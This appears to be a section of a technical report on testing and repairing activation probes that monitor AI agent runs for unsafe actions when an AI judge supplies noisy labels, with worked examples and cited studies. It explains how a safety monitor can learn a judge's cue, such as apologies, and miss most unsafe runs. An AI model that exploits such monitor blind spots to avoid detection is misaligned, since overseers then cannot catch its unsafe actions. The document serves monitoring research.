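The nearest evidence comes from *PROBE* (2026), which studies a model trained to audit agents for policy violations, not a probe on activations. An AI judge's verdicts formed part of the training reward. When people later labelled 207 cases, they found violations in 42. The judge had flagged 159 cases, including 121 with no violation, and had missed 4 of the violations. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.90, its specificity 0.27 and its J only 0.17. The human labellers disagreed on only one case, so an unclear task cannot explain the judge's errors.

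With these labels, the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" averages would be about 16% of its correct length, even if the judge's errors depended only on the true class. They probably depended on more than that, since the judge's precision varied between policies, and every flag was wrong on one policy that *PROBE* classes as critical. A probe trained on these verdicts could fit them partly by recognising which policy was involved, whether or not the agent had broken it.

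## Testing and repairing a probe with human labels

Evaluators usually test a probe on held-out runs labelled by the same judge that labelled its training data. This test makes a good probe look poor if the judge's errors are random, and makes a bad probe look excellent if the probe has learned the judge's errors.

### How random errors lower the AUROC

A probe's AUROC against the judge's labels is the chance that it scores a random flagged run above a random unflagged one. Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether a run is truly unsafe, and call the probe's true AUROC A. Each pair of runs then falls into one of three cases:

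- The flagged run is unsafe and the unflagged one is safe. This has probability precision × (1 − miss share), and the flagged run scores higher with probability A.
- The flagged run is safe and the unflagged one is unsafe. This has probability (1 − precision) × miss share, and the flagged run scores higher with probability 1 − A.
- Both runs are safe or both are unsafe. The flagged run scores higher half the time.

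Multiplying each pair of probabilities, adding the results and subtracting one half gives:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (precision − miss share) × (A − 0.5)

Menon and colleagues prove this for any method that assigns scores. In the running example, precision minus the miss share is 0.254, so a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.627. Probes with true AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.90 would have measured values of 0.625 and 0.602, and a developer who saw these figures might abandon all three.

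The measured AUROC also changes with the unsafe rate, although the true AUROC does not. If half the runs were unsafe, the same judge and the same probe, with a true AUROC of 0.99, would give a measured AUROC of 0.90.

Judge errors also lower a probe's measured detection rate. Suppose a probe catches 75% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Only a quarter of the runs that the judge flagged are unsafe, so the probe would flag about 20% of them, and its detection rate would appear to be 20% instead of 75%.

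An evaluator who knows the precision and miss share can solve the formula for A, but this also magnifies random error. With 660 flagged runs, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013. Solving for A divides that error by 0.254, which raises it to about 0.05. That is too large to distinguish a good probe from an excellent one.

### How copied errors raise it

In the earlier apology example, the unsafe behaviour is deleting files, but the judge flags every run in which the agent apologises. The table compares a perfect deletion detector with the difference-of-averages probe trained on the judge's labels.

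| Probe | AUROC, judge's labels | AUROC, human labels | Unsafe runs caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect deletion detector | 0.627 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Probe trained on the judge's labels | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 5% |

A developer who compared the probes on judge-labelled runs would pick the one that misses 95% of the unsafe runs. Even the AUROC on human labels shows little of the problem, so the developer also needs to measure the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

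The formula implies that if the judge's errors depended only on the true class, no probe's measured score could exceed 0.5 + (precision − miss share)/2. A score well above that limit means the probe has learned something about the judge's mistakes. The AgentDecept probe's 0.979 is within the limit only if the judge's precision minus its miss share was at least 0.958 on those runs. Either the judge was almost always right or the probe copied some of its errors, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

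*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own probes, which detect factual errors and were trained on GPT-5-mini's labels. On 1,853 answers with human labels, GPT-5-mini missed almost none of the wrong ones but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong. These were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. A probe trained on such labels could learn to recognise hedging.

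### Measuring detection and false alarms

To avoid both problems, people can label a sample of new runs. The sample does not have to be uniform if the evaluator uses the inverse-probability weights described earlier. For a threshold fixed in advance:

detection rate = weight of unsafe runs above the threshold / weight of all unsafe runs

The false-alarm rate is the same ratio for safe runs. To compute an AUROC, the evaluator compares every unsafe run with every safe run and weights each pair by the product of the two runs' weights.

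Suppose the probe flags 250 of 10,000 new runs, 150 of them correctly, and misses 50 unsafe runs. People label 100 of the flagged runs and find 60 unsafe. They also label 300 of the other 9,750 runs and find 2 unsafe.

| | Unweighted | Weighted | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 97% | 70% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 11.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The sample contains far too many flagged runs, so leaving out the weights inflates both rates. The weighted detection rate is still very uncertain because it depends on two missed runs, each of which represents 32.5 runs. An exact 95% interval for the share of unsafe runs in the second group gives a detection rate between about 39% and 95%. The evaluator could narrow this range by sampling separately from the runs that the judge flagged and the probe did not, where misses are easier to find.

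This test cannot include runs used to train the probe. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can fit almost any set of labels on 4,096 runs, even random labels, so a perfect score on its training data is no evidence that it works. The evaluator should also exclude runs used to choose the layer or the threshold.

New attempts at old tasks can also leak information, and a normal-looking AUROC does not rule out leakage that affects other conclusions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on Qwen3 models' attempts at maths problems. In one version of the experiment, they split the attempts at random, so 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. For the smaller model, this barely changed the AUROC for predicting wrong answers (0.817 instead of 0.814), but it more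 than doubled the estimated difference in how often the probe missed two kinds of failure, from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

### Comparing the probe with simple rules

A probe may do no better than a rule that ignores the activations, such as "flag long runs". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) checks for this by training a logistic regression on word counts, and another on characters, with the same prompts and splits as the probe. It then trains each classifier once on all 450 prompts and tests it on 2,474 prompts from other datasets.

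The second test matters because word-count classifiers can do well when the same telling words appear in the training and test data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that these classifiers were strong on some standard safety benchmarks but got substantially worse when the researchers held out keywords.

Subhnil and colleagues found that a simple rule beat a probe at identifying the step where an attempt at a problem became unrecoverable. They defined that step by sampling many continuations from different points. The rule uses only the number of steps and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. The table shows how often each method came within two steps of the correct step.

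| Model | Best-known single probe design | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

On the 4B model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training settings. The activations may therefore contain more information than the single probes extracted. The researchers also read many activations from slightly the wrong position, and their step labels were noisy, so the result is not evidence that a better probe is impossible.

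Before testing, the same study required a probe to beat the best activation-free method by at least 0.05 AUROC. Its probe for wrong answers reached 0.81, and a classifier using eleven features of the text reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe did better, but by less than the required margin. Setting the margin in advance is good practice because a large test set can make even a trivial advantage statistically significant.

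Some probes pass this kind of check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's query calls for, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted property right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for stronger text-based classifiers.

The evaluator should test simple rules against both the AI judge's labels and human labels. In the apology example, the rule "flag any run that contains an apology" has an AUROC of 0.88 on the judge's labels and 0.50 on human labels. A gap like that identifies the cue that misled the judge, and the evaluator can look for such gaps before training any probe.

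### Checking the flagged training runs

The simplest repair is to have people read the runs that the judge flagged and relabel the safe ones. In the running example, 660 human labels would remove all 490 false flags and leave 170 confirmed unsafe runs.

Relabelling also fixes the apology problem. Apologies now appear in 10 of the 170 unsafe examples (5.9%) and 490 of the 9,830 "safe" ones (5.0%), so the difference-of-averages method would give an apology a weight of about 0.01, down from 0.76 before the check. The weight for a deletion would rise from 0.25 to nearly 1.

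Having people check flagged runs is worthwhile even if the judge's errors are random. With random errors, the 10,000 judge-labelled runs were only about as informative as a correctly labelled set with 41 unsafe runs. People would find that many by reading about 160 of the 660 flagged runs, and the evaluator could use the unflagged runs as safe examples. The evaluator should also keep the false flags they find as safe examples, because these runs contain the judge's cue without the unsafe behaviour and so help the probe distinguish the two.

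Cleaning the labels automatically is cheaper than collecting human labels, but less reliable. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that small text classifiers trained on language models' labels lost accuracy and gave unstable predictions, especially on complex tasks and rarer classes. Filtering the labels and using ensembles only partly solved these problems.

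Evaluators can also use the judge's uncertainty to choose which verdicts people check. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on judges' activations to predict whether each verdict was right. On JudgeBench, a difficult set of comparisons, the probe for a Llama 70B judge had a calibration error of 0.077, against 0.145 for the judge's own stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, the probe's confidence estimates were too low, and its error was slightly higher than the judge's, at 0.067 against 0.045. These probes drew on datasets with about 23,000 labelled comparisons, far more than most safety evaluators have. A judge may also be confident but wrong when it relies on a misleading cue.

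Checking only flagged runs never corrects the labels on the kinds of unsafe behaviour that the judge misses. In the earlier example, the 30 missed runs with a spoken refusal would all stay in the training data as safe examples. People would have to label about 3,100 random unflagged runs to find ten of them.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Training a probe means minimising a loss, which penalises scores that disagree with the labels. For a given run, let L₁ be the loss if its label is unsafe and L₀ the loss if its label is safe. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can replace the usual loss with a corrected one, a method that Natarajan and colleagues analyse:

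- Flagged run: [specificity × L₁ − (1 − sensitivity) × L₀] / J
- Unflagged run: [sensitivity × L₀ − (1 − specificity) × L₁] / J

The judge flags a truly unsafe run with probability equal to its sensitivity. Averaging the two expressions, weighted by the probabilities of a flag and of no flag, cancels L₀ and leaves L₁. On a truly safe run, the average is L₀. The corrected loss therefore equals, on average, the loss that correct labels would give.

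In the example, a flagged run counts as 1.1875 unsafe runs and −0.1875 safe runs, and an unflagged run counts as −0.0625 unsafe runs and 1.0625 safe runs. Over the whole set, these add up to the correct totals of 200 unsafe runs and 9,800 safe ones.

The correction makes the probe's probabilities more accurate when the judge's errors depend only on the true class. It doesn't help when they also depend on a cue, such as an apology. For the difference-of-averages probe, the correction lengthens the difference but keeps its direction, so an apology still has three times the weight of a deletion. The problem is visible in the corrected averages, which would put the frequency of apologies among unsafe runs at an impossible 297%.

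The result also depends on accurate error rates. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected loss would treat the data as containing 321 unsafe runs instead of 200.

The corrected loss can also lead to overfitting. For logistic regression, L₀ − L₁ equals the probe's score s, so the corrected loss is the usual loss minus 0.1875s on flagged runs and plus 0.0625s on unflagged ones. If the probe can perfectly separate flagged from unflagged runs, training can lower this loss without limit by making the scores more extreme. The evaluator needs to penalise large weights to prevent this.

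*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) describes a way to train for AUROC without knowing the error rates. The probe learns from pairs of one flagged and one unflagged run, with a loss that depends on d, the difference between their scores. The loss is symmetric, meaning that its values at d and −d always add up to the same constant, as with 1/(1 + e^d). Label errors then only shrink the average loss and add a constant, so the best probe stays the same. The usual logistic loss is not symmetric, so label errors add terms that can change which probe is best. In the paper's experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many common alternatives on corrupted labels. However, a probe trained this way does not give usable probabilities.

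This method also assumes that errors depend only on the true class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, extends some guarantees to errors that vary between cases. But no such guarantee can cover a judge that mislabels every safe run of a certain kind, as the example judge does with apologies.

### Training on human labels alone

An evaluator can also discard the judge's labels and train the probe only on human labels. This removes the judge's errors from the training data, but 200 random runs would include only about 4 unsafe ones. Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs instead would include about 26 unsafe ones.

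*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested how well probes learn from few positive examples. The probes were trained to detect spam from Gemma-2-9b's activations and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark. The researchers compared training sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives to sets with the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best types of probe.

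| Positive examples | Spam: AUROC | Spam: detection at 1% false alarms | Honesty: AUROC | Honesty: detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce. This suits safety evaluators, who have plenty of safe runs. Only one in 311 of the judge's unflagged runs is unsafe, so they would probably be good enough as negatives unless the unsafe ones share a feature that the probe needs to learn.

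The gains did not carry over reliably to new data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised or lowered the AUROC by about one point and reduced detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 to 6 points. An evaluator who trains a probe on a few examples from one agent should therefore expect it to be less reliable on another.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Adding one synthetic example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding many more made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated emails. Like checked flags, synthetic examples based on known unsafe runs are unlikely to include kinds of unsafe behaviour that nobody has found.

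*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with probes that read a judge's own activations and predict which of two answers people prefer. With 256 human labels for each of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, the probes were right 68.2% of the time, against 56.8% for the verdicts. When a prompt told the judges to ignore length and position, their verdicts were right 61.7% of the time.

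Nearly all the advantage came from two benchmarks where answer length predicts human preference. A separate comparison of four judges, also with 256 labels, included a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Benchmark | Judge's verdict | Probe | Lightly fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 43.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.7% | 59.2% | 75.3% |

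On the safety data, the probe did worse than the judge's verdict, which it was meant to improve. With another judge and 3,349 labels, the probe roughly matched the verdict on safety, scoring 70.7% against the verdict's 71.6%.

Comparing probes with simple rules also matters on LLMBar, whose designers made the worse answer look better. A classifier that used only length was right about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the probes, which averaged 76%. But the probes had learned more than length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, a probe on the judges' full activations was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels.

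These results only weakly support using such a probe to judge agent runs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram had judges score one answer at a time, which is closer to how a safety judge works, the probes gave no clear advantage. A probe trained on LLMBar also did much worse than the judge's verdict when both were tested on another benchmark. The human labels therefore need to come from the kind of runs that the probe will monitor.

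### Adding a human-measured correction to the loss

An evaluator can combine both kinds of label by applying the idea behind prediction-powered inference (PPI) to the training loss:

average loss on all runs with the judge's labels + average of (loss with the human label − loss with the judge's label) on the human-labelled runs

*DeDPO* (2026), which trains image-generation models on preferences, gives a short proof that this kind of loss is unbiased. As with PPI for rates, the proof requires a random human-labelled sample but not an accurate judge. Unlike the correction for known error rates, this loss works even if the judge's errors depend on a cue.

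For logistic regression, the difference between the two losses is (Ẑ − Z) × s, where Ẑ is the judge's label, Z is the human label and s is the probe's score. This difference is zero whenever the two labels agree, so with 200 random human labels in the example, only about ten runs would contribute to the correction, and each would represent 50 runs.

This makes the correction noisy. In the apology example, apologies would appear in 10 runs labelled unsafe by humans, compared with 500 labelled unsafe by the judge. The correction would subtract about 490 on average, but with a standard error of about 150. The corrected count could easily be 160, close to the 200 deletions the probe should learn from. Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, and weighting them properly, would cut the standard error to under 30.

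A probe with thousands of weights can also fit those few disagreements too closely, so it needs a strong penalty on large weights. The evaluator can reduce the noise by counting the judge's labels less, as PPI++ does when estimating rates.

*ABC-Align* (2026) shows that with n human labels, the variance of the corrected training signal falls only in proportion to 1/n, and that adding more AI labels cannot reduce it further unless they correlate perfectly with the human ones. Its method accepts some bias to reduce the variance. This works best when the AI labels' bias is small, so it would be risky with a judge that follows a cue.

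*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two corrections for logistic regression on four sets of short texts: PPI and design-based supervised learning, which builds corrected labels using the known chance that an expert labelled each text. On average, both gave estimates closer to a reference model's than a small number of expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but was less consistent between datasets. These results are encouraging for the basic approach, but the study did not test probes on activations. Such probes have far more weights to estimate and more room for overfitting.

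With a small budget, checking flagged runs is probably the better first step. It removes false flags directly instead of estimating their effect from a sample, and it needs no special training method. The PPI-style loss makes more sense when there are too many flagged runs to read.

### Using a probe to estimate an unsafe rate

A probe with a threshold is another imperfect judge. The earlier probe, which catches 75% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, would flag 2.5% of all runs when the true unsafe rate is 2%. If the true rate fell to 0.2%, it would still flag about 1.1%.

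Averaging the probe's probabilities does not avoid the problem. Fitting a logistic regression normally sets its constant b so that the average predicted probability on the training data equals the share of positive labels. That average is 6.6% if the evaluator trains the probe on the example judge's flags, and 50% if the evaluator uses equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs.

The probe therefore needs the same correction as a judge, using human labels on a random sample of the runs under evaluation. With PPI++, 200 human labels combined with this probe's flags would be as useful as about 360 human labels alone, compared with 250 for the example judge. The probe would help more because it raises far fewer false alarms, even though it catches fewer unsafe runs.

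The labels for this correction must be separate from those used to train the probe. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to predict human answers, and uses each human label either to train the model or to measure its error. If an evaluator used the same labels for both, a probe that fitted them perfectly would seem to make no errors. The measured gap would be zero, and the "corrected" rate would equal the probe's raw flag rate.

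A probe trained on a judge's labels may miss the same unsafe runs as the judge, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm either rate. People would find the missed runs only by reading a random sample of the runs that neither flagged.
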